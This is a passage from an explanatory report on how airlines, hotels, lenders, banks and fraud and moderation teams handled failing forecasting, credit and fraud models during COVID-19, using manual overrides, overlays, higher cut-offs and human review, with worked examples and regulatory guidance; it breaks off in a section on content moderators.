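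Other airlines looked for data that would show changes sooner. Lufthansa added COVID-19 case numbers and vaccination rates to its forecasts, and Southwest used counts of passengers at airport security. Alaska Airlines found that internet searches for "vaccine appointment" predicted bookings a week ahead. Garrow and colleagues report that flight searches were the most common new source. They describe a test by the travel technology company Sabre on the 250 largest markets in North America, in which adding search data to a machine learning model that used only past data cut its average error from 17.7% to 6.3%.

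### A machine learning adviser for analysts

Air Canada already had a machine learning tool to help its analysts. The existing revenue management system makes a forecast with traditional statistics, and a neural network makes another from the same bookings and additional inputs. The tool finds where the two forecasts differ most, looks for what those cases have in common, and recommends a change. For example, it might flag the traditional forecast as too low for Monday flights leaving in two to three weeks. The analyst can accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

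Garrow and colleagues report that this approach made forecasts more than 25% more accurate on average across 60 routes, but they used data from before the pandemic, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy in 2020. Air Canada's team also trained the neural network on artificial data representing different speeds of recovery from the pandemic, so analysts could see how much the result depended on the scenario.

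Several airlines preferred to let an analyst decide. Mirco Bharpalani, head of data and analytics at the Lufthansa Group, said that the new data sources sometimes contradicted each other and "someone has to make up his mind on it". This arrangement also helps in a shock, because if the neural network fails, analysts can ignore it without switching off any system that sells tickets, and they have recent practice at changing the forecast.

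Analysts can also reject good advice, as the online grocer's buyers apparently did. The published account of Air Canada's tool doesn't report how often analysts accepted its recommendations or whether the rejected ones were right.

### Why the fallback existed, and the staff who left

Airlines could return to manual forecasting quickly because they had never fully stopped using it, whereas Amazon's vendor managers no longer handled ordering. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) found that airlines and railways relied on analysts who examined booking patterns by hand to catch unusual demand. These analysts knew the fares and routes, and their software already let them enter changes.

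The fact that analysts were responsible for adjusting forecasts doesn't prove they did it well, and the same 2019 paper proposes detecting unusual demand automatically because human forecasts can be biased. Before 2020, analysts were also mostly correcting forecasts that were roughly right. Adding passengers for a trade fair helped them learn the software but was poor preparation for estimating demand after a border had closed.

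Airlines were also reducing staff just as the manual work increased. American Airlines announced in May 2020 that it would cut 30% of its management and support staff, about 5,100 jobs (Fortune, *American Airlines to cut 30% of management and support staff*, 2020). Garrow's *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (2022) reports that nearly 17,000 people left Delta through a voluntary package, after an average of almost 25 years at the company. Garrow says that early retirements left a gap in institutional knowledge across the industry. Neither figure is specific to revenue management, and there appears to be no published count of the analysts who left.

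United Airlines says that its support teams had "sharply limited resources" and concentrated on modest improvements. Amadeus expected airlines to restart with fewer staff and suggested returning to automation with machine learning, partly to make up for the shortage.

Each analyst's workload may not have risen as much as the job cuts suggest, because there were fewer flights. US airlines had 37% fewer departures in early January 2021 than before the pandemic. If an airline had also cut 30% of its analysts, each remaining analyst would have had about 10% fewer flights than before. But those flights needed more attention, since airlines were changing their schedules as little as three weeks before departure.

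Replacing experienced analysts would have been slow. FLYR, which sells a competing system and advertises it as easy to learn, says a new analyst can take up to six months to learn an airline's revenue management system. Even if FLYR exaggerates, an airline that lost its analysts in June could not have counted on having trained replacements that summer.

### Hotel revenue managers

Hotels face much the same problem as airlines, because they can't sell a room once the night has passed. Many use software that recommends prices, which revenue managers can change. *Manager perceptions of big data reliability in revenue management* found that managers still took part in every stage of pricing, even though the software could have done it without them, mainly because they did not trust it to. That distrust may have been inefficient in ordinary years, but it kept managers in practice at setting prices.

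Hotels seem to have protected revenue management staff better than airlines did. A Revenue Hub article based on conversations with more than thirty revenue managers reports that most hotel companies were more likely to keep revenue management staff than sales and marketing staff. The managers said they updated even weekly forecasts several times a day. One said the goal at the height of the pandemic was to "help pay the mortgage and keep the lights on". The article may have missed managers who had lost their jobs, which would make the profession look safer than it was.

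At the end of 2020, the consulting firm ZS and a hotel industry association surveyed 145 revenue managers at US hotels. They reported overriding their system's recommendations about 39% of the time on average, according to ZS's *Are revenue managers spending enough time actually generating revenue?* The figure was 47% at upscale hotels and 67% at casinos. Managers of a single hotel overrode recommendations more often than managers of several (43% versus 36%).

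ZS considers this rate of overrides too high. It argues that most systems should have adjusted to the pandemic after six to eight months, and suspects that many managers override prices because they don't know how to question the software. That would be a serious weakness in a fallback, since managers who can't tell why a system is wrong will have trouble telling when they can rely on it again. But ZS doesn't report whether the overrides made or lost money, or how often managers overrode prices before the pandemic. Hotels were also still facing new outbreaks and last-minute cancellations in late 2020, so the systems may not have adjusted by then.

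Small hotels often had no such system to turn off. According to *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*, many had forecast each day's occupancy from the same date a year earlier, a rule that was useless in 2020. The study extends a simple statistical method called additive pickup, which adds the number of bookings a hotel usually gains before a date to the number it already has. If a hotel has 12 rooms booked for next Saturday and recent Saturdays gained 20 in their last week, the forecast is 32. A manager can do this on paper, and the forecast will respond to a slump within weeks if the hotel uses only recent dates.

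### No measured results for manual control

No published study appears to report an airline's revenue or forecast error under manual control in 2020. Airlines may not have had these numbers themselves. Bacon says in *How to forecast more accurately*, an airline trade article, that airlines don't always measure forecast accuracy in a disciplined way.

Laage, Frejinger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessing the Impact* that airlines usually judge a change to their system by comparing revenue with the previous year or with a similar market. Even in a normal year, revenue can differ between years or markets by more than the effect of the change, which is often only 1–3%. In 2020, a comparison with 2019 would have been meaningless. COVID-19 also disrupted a trial of better demand forecasts at Air Canada and made its effect impossible to assess.

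Laage and colleagues developed a better method using Air Canada's data. It involves changing the system on some routes and using revenue from the others to predict what the changed routes would have earned without the change. Their predictions were within about 1%, accurate enough to detect an effect of around 2%. An airline could only have used this method in 2020 if it had left some routes under the old forecast, and if the relation between revenue on the two groups of routes had stayed stable while countries opened and closed their borders.

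Airlines with a frozen forecast could compare it with the analysts' numbers, but almost any large cut would have beaten a forecast based on 2019. An adjusted forecast such as the one Amadeus built would have been a more informative comparison, but it was not yet available in the spring of 2020.

### Manual controls in today's software

Some of the controls that analysts needed in the pandemic are now standard in the software. In March 2026, Jander described two of them in PROS's product. Censoring makes the system treat chosen weeks or months of history as missing data instead of low demand. An influence raises or lowers a forecast. For a market where demand collapsed for ten weeks, Jander suggested censoring those weeks and adding a modest upward influence for the next quarter. Analysts can also mark a single day of abnormal no-shows as bad data, and the system automatically ignores cancelled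 flights.

PROS was already using censoring during the pandemic. The company sent some airlines recommended settings based on its predictions of the global recovery, according to PROS's *COVID Task Force 7*. Analysts at those airlines could enter the settings by hand, but part of the judgment behind them came from the software supplier.

Analysts can also set how quickly a forecast reacts to new bookings, as Reuters Events' *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’* describes. If the forecast is 100, actual demand is 30, and the system gives new data a weight of 10%, the next forecast is 93. With a weight of 50%, it is 65. Like Instacart's shorter window, a higher weight adds noise in normal weeks, so someone has to remember to lower it again.

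All of these controls require a guess about the future. An analyst who censors the slump assumes that the old demand will return. If business travelers have permanently replaced some trips with video calls, the forecast will be too high and the airline will hold seats for people who never book. Jander sets no limit on how long censoring should last and says many airlines remove several months and then reassess.

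Some airlines looked to replace their whole revenue management system instead. Judson Rollins, a consultant and former revenue manager at Air New Zealand, said in Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* that people at ten airlines had said their carriers were looking for a new one. He said that with so few passengers, disruption would never cost less. Established suppliers responded by changing their products, and PROS added flight searches and a model of COVID-19 closures to its forecasts.

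## Lenders that tightened credit by hand

A lender may wait a year or more to learn that it misjudged a borrower. In the spring of 2020, lenders had to decide how far to trust their credit models before they could tell from losses whether the models were wrong. Some demanded higher scores from applicants or added a manual risk factor to the scores. Banks could also add to their models' estimates of future losses. Many online lenders to small businesses stopped lending.

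### From a borrower's record to a decision

A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default (fail to repay as agreed) within a set period, such as a year. Its inputs come from the loan application and from a credit bureau, a company that records people's debts and payments. Many lenders use logistic regression, a simple statistical method in which each fact about the borrower adds or subtracts points and the total determines the odds of repayment. Others use machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns but learns from the same kind of records.

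A lender that earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default breaks even when the odds of repayment are 15 to 1, because the profit on fifteen repaid loans covers the loss on one default. At those odds, the probability of default is 1 / (1 + 15), or 6.25%. If applicants with a score of 620 have odds of 15 to 1, the lender should accept scores of 620 and above.

US car lenders use software to decide many loan applications without human review, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025). The software approves applicants with clean records, rejects clearly risky ones and sends the rest to a credit analyst. It uses the applicant's FICO score (a standard US credit score), the lender's own score, the size of the loan relative to the car's value, and the payments relative to income. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation and judges the application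 separately. For example, an analyst may disregard an old bankruptcy that still lowers the score of someone whose finances are now sound, or ask for proof of an income that looks too high for the job.

US mortgage lenders have a similar arrangement. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many of their loans, provide software that either accepts an application or refers it for manual review. Both kinds of lender therefore had staff who could judge loans, though only for a fraction of applications.

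### Good records in a bad economy

Dilts Marshall (2020) reported for Reuters that measures to contain the virus had put 16 million Americans out of work by April 11, 2020. Credit records were slow to show these job losses because many lenders let borrowers put off payments and governments sent people money. A borrower who lost a job in April might still have had no missed payments on record in July. Khoei notes that this support temporarily raised US credit scores.

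Small firms that applied for loans also looked healthier as the economy got worse. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a US website that passes small businesses' applications to dozens of online lenders. It had more than twice as many applicants in March 2020 as in March 2019. Their average FICO score rose from 652 to 671, their sales were 34% higher and their bank balances 47% higher. Presumably, firms that would not normally have used such lenders were looking for cash. But these measures described the past, and a restaurant with excellent sales until February could have none in April.

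Lenders could not retrain their models until they had new repayment records, and payment holidays distorted those records. A model trained on data from those months could have learned that losing a job hardly affects repayment, which was true only while the support lasted.

Models that predict losses from economic conditions could fail in the opposite direction. If a model has learned from past recessions that a large rise in unemployment doubles defaults, it will predict too many defaults when the government replaces most of the lost wages. Before correcting a model, staff had to work out whether it was predicting too many defaults or too few.

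### What UK banks reported

The best survey of how banks' models performed during the pandemic is the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). In August 2020 the Bank surveyed 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK. The 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets. The Bank also surveyed six insurers but left them out of the results because they were too few to represent the industry.

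About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine, said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. Yet half said it had made machine learning and data science more important to them, and none expected them to become less important. Only a third reported an increase in existing or planned projects, so some of this interest had not yet led to new work.

A bank that finds its credit model has got worse can still want more automation because its branches are closed and its staff are at home. About 35% of banks also reported a positive effect on the technologies that support remote working.

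The survey has limits as evidence about lending. Banks could describe an effect as small or large, but the results don't show how much accuracy their models lost or whether those models mattered to their business. The questions also covered machine learning in general, which banks use for fraud and money-laundering checks as well as for loans. By August, few loans made after the lockdowns had had time to default, so some banks that reported no damage may not yet have been able to see it in their credit models.

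### Higher cut-offs

The simplest response was to keep using credit scores but raise the minimum. From April 14, 2020, JPMorgan Chase required a credit score of at least 700 and a 20% down payment for most new mortgages. The bank told Dilts Marshall that the change was temporary and due to economic uncertainty. Wells Fargo raised its minimum score to 680 for government-backed loans that it bought from smaller lenders, according to Fortune (2020). Federally supported home-buying programs typically required only a score of 580 and a 3.5% down payment.

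How far a lender should raise its cut-off depends on how much riskier borrowers have become. In the table, which continues the invented example, the odds of repayment double with every 40-point increase in score.

| Score | Odds of repayment in normal times | Probability of default in normal times | Probability of default if the odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| 660 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
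| 700 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% |

If the odds halve for everyone, the lender can return to its break-even point by raising the cut-off from 620 to 660. The old model still ranks borrowers correctly, so the lender doesn't need a new one.

However, the lockdowns did not affect everyone equally. Suppose the odds of repayment fall to a quarter of their old level for restaurant workers and stay the same for office workers. With a cut-off of 660, the lender accepts a restaurant worker whose odds are now 7.5 to 1, and loses money on such loans on average. It also rejects an office worker with a score of 640, whose odds are still about 21 to 1, and no single cut-off can correct both mistakes.

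The down payment protects the bank even if it can't predict who will lose a job. On a $300,000 house, a buyer who puts down 3.5% borrows $289,500, while one who puts down 20% borrows $240,000. If the buyer defaults and the house sells for 15% less than it cost, the bank receives $255,000 before expenses. It loses $34,500 on the first loan and recovers the second in full. The down payment may therefore be the more useful of JPMorgan's two requirements for a bank that doubts its scores.

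These rules also shut people out, including some who would have repaid. Michael Neal of the Urban Institute, a research organization, told Fortune that riskier borrowers could get a mortgage in March by paying more, but that now "some people are just not going to get mortgages."

JPMorgan's decision to raise its cut-off is weak evidence that the bank distrusted its models. Bloomberg (2020) reports that the bank also wanted to free staff for a rise in refinancing requests and faced delays caused by working from home and closed businesses. A higher cut-off reduces the number of applications staff have to process, whether or not the model works. The bank exempted existing mortgage customers, whose payment history it already knew, and borrowers in its DreaMaker loan program.

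### A risk factor on top of the score

A manual risk factor, like the one a company interviewed by MIT Sloan Management Review added to its customer scores, lets a lender tighten credit for some borrowers without raising the cut-off for everyone. In the restaurant example, the odds fall to a quarter, which is two halvings, or 80 points. If staff subtract 80 points from every restaurant worker's score and leave the cut-off at 620, a restaurant worker needs a score of 700 before the adjustment to get a loan, while an office worker still needs 620.

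Subtracting 80 points from restaurant workers' scores is more precise than raising the cut-off for everyone, but only if 80 is about right. If the cut-off is 620 and the true effect is 40 points, the lender turns away restaurant workers with scores between 660 and 700 who would have been profitable customers. Nobody had repayment records from a lockdown to use in estimating the effect. The lender also needs to know each applicant's job or industry and check that using it does not discriminate unlawfully, since occupation can be related to race or sex.

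Khoei argues that US lenders were slow to change their automated rules partly because major changes typically needed approval from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. But large mortgage lenders raised their cut-offs within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The lack of new repayment data better explains why lenders didn't retrain their models, though they could still have added a rough factor by hand without it.

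### Overlays on loan losses

Banks also use credit models to estimate how much they will lose on loans they have already made, so that they can set money aside. The usual formula is

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

An overlay is an amount or rule that staff add to a model's result because they think the model misses a risk. Banks and supervisors also call it a post-model adjustment. It changes the bank's accounts but does not affect decisions on individual applicants.

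Suppose a bank has lent $200 million to small firms. Its model gives a default probability of 3% and assumes that the bank loses half of what a defaulting firm owes, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.5 × $200 million = $3 million. A quarter of the firms, owing $50 million, are on payment holidays, and the model treats them as healthy because they have missed no payments. After talking to some of these firms, the bank's staff estimate the group's default probability at 15%, 12 percentage points above the model's figure. They add a manual adjustment, or overlay, of 0.12 × 0.5 × $50 million = $3 million, so the bank sets aside $6 million in total.

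When the holidays end, some of these firms start to miss payments, which raises the model's own estimate. If the staff were right, that estimate rises to $6 million, and the bank has to remove the overlay to avoid counting the same risk twice.

| | Model's estimate | Overlay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the payment holidays | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Afterwards, overlay removed | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
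| Afterwards, overlay left in place | $6 million | $3 million | $9 million |

A bank can forget an overlay just as a planner can forget an entry in a demand forecast. The bank may be less motivated to find it, because an overlay that is too large makes the bank look cautious and raises reported profit when it is later released.

Later losses are a poor test of whether the overlays of 2020 were right. If only 5% of the firms on payment holidays eventually default, the staff may have been too pessimistic, or the government may have extended its support and saved firms that would otherwise have failed. An April estimate of 15% could have been sensible even if fewer firms defaulted. As with planners' overrides, a fair test needs the model's original result and the staff's reasons, which a bank's total provision for bad loans does not show.

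### Analysts against software in car lending

Khoei's study is the most direct test of whether people judged borrowers better than software did after the shock. US lenders that sell bundles of car loans to investors have to publish data on each loan, including whether software or a person approved it. Khoei used the data on new-car loans from 2018 to 2022.

The main comparison covers the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At Nissan, the share of loans that software approves without an analyst jumps by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumps by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 percentage points at 700. Someone with a score of 719 is much like someone with 721 but is more likely to have had an analyst look at the application. Comparing about 180,000 loans within 20 points of these scores should therefore show the analyst's effect.

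Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between the two methods for loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made afterwards, those approved by software were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months.

The finding that analysts did better is more believable than the last figure, 14.3 points, which is suspiciously large given that only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing the threshold changes who decides only some of the loans, so the method divides the difference in defaults by the difference in the share of loans that software approved. In the main estimates, that share rises by only about 5.5 points for loans made after the pandemic began, so a result of 14.3 corresponds to an actual difference in defaults of about 0.8 points (14.3 × 0.055). Dividing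 0.8 by the jumps of 16 to 24 points that Khoei reports elsewhere would give an effect of roughly 3 to 5 points.

Khoei compared lenders that approve almost all car loans automatically, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that use both software and analysts, such as Ally and Toyota. After the pandemic began, the share of loans that defaulted within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the automated lenders. The increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, low incomes or small down payments. Khoei adjusted for credit score, income, state and vehicle, but the two groups of lenders also have different customers and dealers, which could explain part of the gap.

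The analysts seem to have helped partly by lending less. Compared with software-approved loans, theirs became smaller, shorter and lower relative to the car's value. Khoei thinks they expected layoffs in certain industries and saw that support payments had inflated credit scores. That is plausible, but the data include only each loan's terms, not the analyst's reasons. Software-approved loans also became more expensive, probably because lenders wanted to cover the extra risk, and the higher payments may have caused some defaults.

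Mixed lenders moved little work to their analysts, with the share of loans approved by software falling by only 2.6 percentage points. If analysts normally handle 20% of loans, this shift would increase their work by 13%, whereas giving them half of the automated loans would triple it. Khoei argues that lenders couldn't find and train enough people in time. The study does not measure staffing, so another possibility is that lenders were satisfied with their software or unwilling to pay for more reviews. Fully automated lenders had no analysts to take on the work.

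Analysts are not generally better than software. Khoei cites a randomized experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams in which, under stable conditions, an algorithm made more profitable car loans than people did, with fewer defaults. The analysts' advantage after the shock shrank within about three years, probably because lenders had updated their models. A lender that keeps analysts for emergencies may make somewhat worse decisions in ordinary years, unless it gives them mainly the cases they handle well.

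By contrast, *Were fintech firms “cream-skimming” the best borrowers?* finds that personal loans from online lenders defaulted less than traditional ones, in data that include the pandemic. It attributes the difference to a rating system that combines AI with data missing from ordinary credit records. This doesn't directly contradict Khoei, since a lender can have better borrowers overall and still lose part of its advantage in a shock, but it is a reason not to extend the result for car loans to all automated lending.

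### Why online lenders stopped

Online lenders to small businesses withdrew the most completely. Ben-David and colleagues studied a website that handled roughly 10% of such lending in the US. After adjusting for differences between applicants, they found that an applicant's chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March 2020. The number of loans made fell by about 80% between February and the last week of March.

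Applications had doubled, so weak demand did not cause the fall. The lenders answered applications at least as fast as before, so they were not overwhelmed either. Most of the fall came before Congress approved the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small firms government-backed loans.

In a draft revised in November 2022, Ben-David and colleagues considered whether the lenders had stopped lending because they could no longer judge risk or because they had run out of money. Unlike banks, these lenders take no deposits, so they borrow from banks and investors, often using the loans they have made as security, or sell the loans soon after making them. When borrowers start missing payments, the loans lose value, the lender may break the terms of its own borrowing, and banks and investors stop providing new money.

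The draft attributed the fall in lending mainly to lenders running short of money to lend. If they had become worried about risk, they should have raised prices, avoided restaurants and preferred applicants with high scores. But the terms they offered barely changed until the last week of March, and the chance of an offer fell about as much for strong applicants as for weak ones. Lenders did cut offers to restaurants by more than offers to other firms, but this explained little of the overall fall. A typical lender kept lending at its February level and then suddenly stopped.

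The researchers also compared how different lenders treated the same application. Normally, a lender that accepts riskier customers is more likely to make an offer, but in March 2020 cautious lenders were making offers to applicants whom less cautious ones had turned down. Because the applicant was the same, the difference had to come from the lenders, and the researchers concluded that those with the riskiest loans had run short of money first.

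In *Models behaving badly*, the version published in the *Review of Finance*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) instead suggest that lenders kept using their existing models without adjusting them for the pandemic, then realized the models were inadequate and halted lending. On this reading, loan terms stayed the same because the software could not respond to lockdowns, and lending stopped suddenly when managers switched the software off.

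The comparison of identical applications shows that the cause lay with the lender, but it can't settle the matter, because a lender that no longer trusts its model will also turn away good and bad applicants alike. The fact that the riskiest lenders stopped first doesn't settle it either. Their loans would have lost value soonest, but their models may also have been the least reliable, since Khoei found that automated car lending did worst with low-score borrowers.

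There is separate evidence that funding was scarce. Ben-David and colleagues' draft shows that the prices of investments tied to online lending collapsed in March. Riley (2020) reported in PaymentsJournal in May that the credit rating agency Kroll had found that three online business lenders had breached limits in the deals that funded their loans. Such a breach can force a lender to pass repayments to investors instead of making new loans. Kroll said the risks were not specific to any one company or its way of judging borrowers. But the lenders may have stopped lending before the breaches, so the breaches don't prove what caused the halt.

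Some lenders probably stopped lending because they distrusted their models and others because they lost funding. Both reasons may have applied to the same lender, since investors who doubt a lender's model have good reason to stop funding its loans. The best way to distinguish the two would be to check how much funding each lender still had available on the day it stopped. A lender that stopped with funding unused must have distrusted its model or feared losing the funding later, while one with no funding left would have had to stop even if its model were perfect.

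Banks kept lending to small businesses, and the published paper attributes this partly to their relationships with borrowers. A loan officer who knows a restaurant's owner can ask whether takeaway orders are covering the rent. But banks also had collateral and could expect new deposits, as usually happens in a crisis, so their record doesn't show how much the loan officers' judgment contributed. The online lenders had neither the relationships nor the staff to lend on that kind of judgment. Even with plenty of money, they could realistically only have trusted the model, applied a crude rule or stopped lending.

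### What supervisors now expect

*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, sets out how banks should handle overlays. The principles took effect in May 2024, so they did not apply to the overlays of 2020. They cover UK banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. An amendment in the authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only a paragraph on newly approved firms and did not change the guidance on overlays.

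A bank should record why it needs an overlay, how staff calculate it, and when they should reduce or remove it. Someone independent has to review it, and senior managers have to support it if the model is important. Reports should show the model's result with and without the overlay. In the payment holiday example, managers would see both the $3 million and the $6 million, along with a rule such as reducing the overlay as firms resume payments. If staff keep adding an overlay for the same reason, the bank should consider whether the model needs repair.

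The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider limiting the use of a model that performs badly, or banning it for certain purposes. Banks should decide in advance how large an error they will tolerate and what to do if a model exceeds it. The measures the regulator suggests include alternative models, closer review and more frequent monitoring. In its principles on failing models, it does not ask banks to keep enough staff to judge loans without a model.

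US guidance is looser and sets no requirement for operating without a failed model. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment," depending on the bank's own policy. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

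Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before completing the usual checks, provided it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. A lender could therefore use a hastily retrained credit model in a sudden shock and still follow the guidance.

The US guidance on models excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it may not apply if a bank replaces a failed credit model with a rule that rejects everyone with a credit score below 700. The UK principles also ask banks to consider similar controls for complex rules that have an important effect on their business, though a single cut-off is not very complex.

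The UK and the US are still working out how to treat newer AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes meetings with 21 firms about applying the UK principles to AI and machine learning. The US guidance covers conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, says it plans to request information on how banks use these tools. The notice also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

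All of these documents are for banks. They don't directly cover online lenders that take no deposits and fund their own loans, like many of those that stopped lending in March 2020, even though such lenders are less likely to have loan officers who could take over from their models.

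## Fraud checks and content moderation when reviewers were scarce

Online shops and social media platforms divide decisions between software and people, as some car lenders do, but on a far larger scale. A model scores each payment or post, software handles the clear cases, and human reviewers decide the doubtful ones. In the spring of 2020, many of these reviewers could not get to their workplaces.

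### From a score to a sale, a block or a review

Online shops use a model to estimate the probability that an order is fraudulent, for example because the buyer is using a stolen card. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work at the travel site Booking.com, describes a decision system that combines the model's score with rules that fraud investigators have written. The system accepts the order, blocks it, asks the buyer for more proof, or sends the case to an investigator. A shop might accept orders with a fraud probability below 5%, block those above 80%, and have people review everything in between.

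Investigators also keep the system up to date. Their verdicts become training examples for the model, and they can write rules against new kinds of fraud they spot. Automatic blocking produces no such verdicts. Because a blocked payment never goes through, no cardholder complains about it, and the shop may never learn whether it turned away a thief or a customer.

Video and social media platforms handle posts that may break their rules in a similar way. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), machine learning picks out potentially harmful videos and sends them to human reviewers. Every quarter, the reviewers find that millions of the flagged videos don't break the rules.

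Reviewer hours limit how many doubtful cases people can decide. Suppose a shop receives a million orders a day, its model flags 1% of them, and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing the 10,000 flagged orders takes 833 hours, or about 119 reviewers working seven hours each. If new buying habits triple the flag rate while half the reviewers are absent, the shop needs 357 reviewers but has about 60. They can review only about 5,000 of the day's 30,000 flagged orders, unless they cut each review to about 50 seconds.

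The shop can't keep 25,000 buyers waiting every day, so it has to accept or refuse most flagged orders without review. If a fraudulent order costs it $100 and a good one earns it $20, refusing pays only when more than one flagged order in six is fraudulent. If 2,000 of the original 10,000 flagged orders were fraudulent, the proportion was one in five, and the shop should refuse any it can't review. If the 20,000 extra flags all come from honest customers with new habits, the proportion falls to one in fifteen, and the shop should accept the orders it can't review.

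Which automatic rule is better can therefore change within days, and the shop needs a few people to notice when it does. A random sample of 200 flagged orders is enough to tell a fraud rate of one in fifteen from one in five, and reviewing it takes about 17 hours.

### Power tools and garden equipment

Fraud models flag purchases that don't fit a customer's past, and the lockdowns changed many honest customers' habits. David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, whose software detects card fraud, told Heaven that his engineers had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. A sudden purchase of such mid-priced goods can look like fraud. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of Heaven's article, adds that such surges set off alerts until Featurespace revamped its models. "Revamped" is probably too strong, since Excell described the adjustment as the only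 change his engineers had to make.

Otherwise, Excell said, the pandemic had not badly affected the company's models. People still bought from Amazon and subscribed to Netflix, but they had mostly stopped buying expensive items and spending in new places, both of which normally raise suspicion. He called the new pattern "a contraction of their old habits".

Feedzai, another seller of fraud detection software, reported that it had not changed its models or alert thresholds. Its models compare each card's recent spending with that card's own average over six or eight weeks, so spending $1,000 in a week can be normal for one customer and suspicious for another. The training data included peaks such as Black Friday, which made stockpiling less unusual compared with that data. Because nearly all payments are genuine, the models also tend to give low fraud scores, so an unfamiliar kind of shop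 is unlikely to cause many false alarms. Feedzai acknowledged that this tendency makes missed fraud the greater worry.

Feedzai's figures are not quite consistent. The company says that both the alert rate and the number of alerts stayed stable during a steep drop in transactions, but if transactions fall by 40% and the number of alerts doesn't change, the alert rate rises by two-thirds. Feedzai and Featurespace also both had customers to reassure. *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, is gloomier, with banks reporting a sharp rise in fraud and detection systems struggling because customers' behavior had changed.

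Data from a major French bank give only limited support to the gloomier view. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) uses 480 million online card payments from 2018 to 2021. On a map that places similar payments close together, samples from 2018–2019 hardly overlapped with samples from 2020–2021. But the bank's data came as two separate datasets, split between 2019 and 2020, so some of the gap may come from how the bank recorded the payments. A model can also keep working when payments change, as long as fraud still stands out from other payments.

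### Merchants reviewed a smaller share of orders

The Merchant Risk Council's *Global Fraud Survey Results 2021* (2021) provides the broadest figures from merchants. The council, a trade group, and Cybersource, a payments company that sells fraud screening, surveyed 650 online merchants in March and April 2021. About three-quarters of the merchants said fraud attempts had risen since before the pandemic.

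| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that staff reviewed | 25% | 20% |
| Reviewed orders that staff declined | 12% | 17% |
| Domestic orders rejected | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Orders that led to chargebacks | 1.3% | 2.7% |

A chargeback is a payment the bank takes back from the merchant after the cardholder disputes it. The doubling suggests that more fraud got through, although customers also dispute payments for other reasons, sometimes dishonestly.

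The share of orders that people reviewed fell, but they didn't necessarily review fewer orders. If a shop's orders grow from 100 to 125 and its staff can check only 25, the share falls from 25% to 20%. Reviewers may then have seen a more suspicious selection, which would explain why they declined a larger share of it. Even in 2021 they approved 83% of the orders they reviewed. That figure is the closest the survey comes to a false alarm rate, but it dates from a year after the first lockdowns, so it can't show what happened to review queues in April 2020.

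No payment firm or merchant appears to have reported pausing its fraud model in 2020. Without a model to pick out the doubtful orders, the shop with a million orders a day would need nearly 12,000 reviewers to check them all, or would have to rely on its investigators' rules and accept the fraud those rules missed. A clothing chain with closed shops could do without a forecast for a few weeks, but an online shop has to decide on every order within minutes, and thieves would soon notice if it stopped checking.

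Merchants were planning for fewer reviewers anyway. In the 2021 survey, 53% wanted to keep manual review but do less of it, and 12% planned to eliminate it. Only 18% expected it to remain a core part of their fraud strategy. Visa's *Global Fraud and Payments Survey Report 2022* (2022) found that most merchants still wanted to depend less on manual review, and that the share of orders they reviewed had fallen again. Manual review takes up 36% of merchants' spending on fraud management, which gives them a reason to cut it. But a merchant that reviews fewer orders also has fewer people to call on when its model starts flagging honest customers.

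### Why moderators couldn't just work from home

In content moderation, the pandemic removed the people first, whereas in most of the forecasting cases the model failed and people then had to take over work they no longer did every day. The moderators still knew how to judge doubtful posts because they had been doing it until the week they went home.

The platforms had set up content review as office work. A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2020) that reviewers had to do some of their work in the office "for safety, privacy and legal reasons". Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* likewise says that staff who handle the most sensitive content or account data could work only on site.

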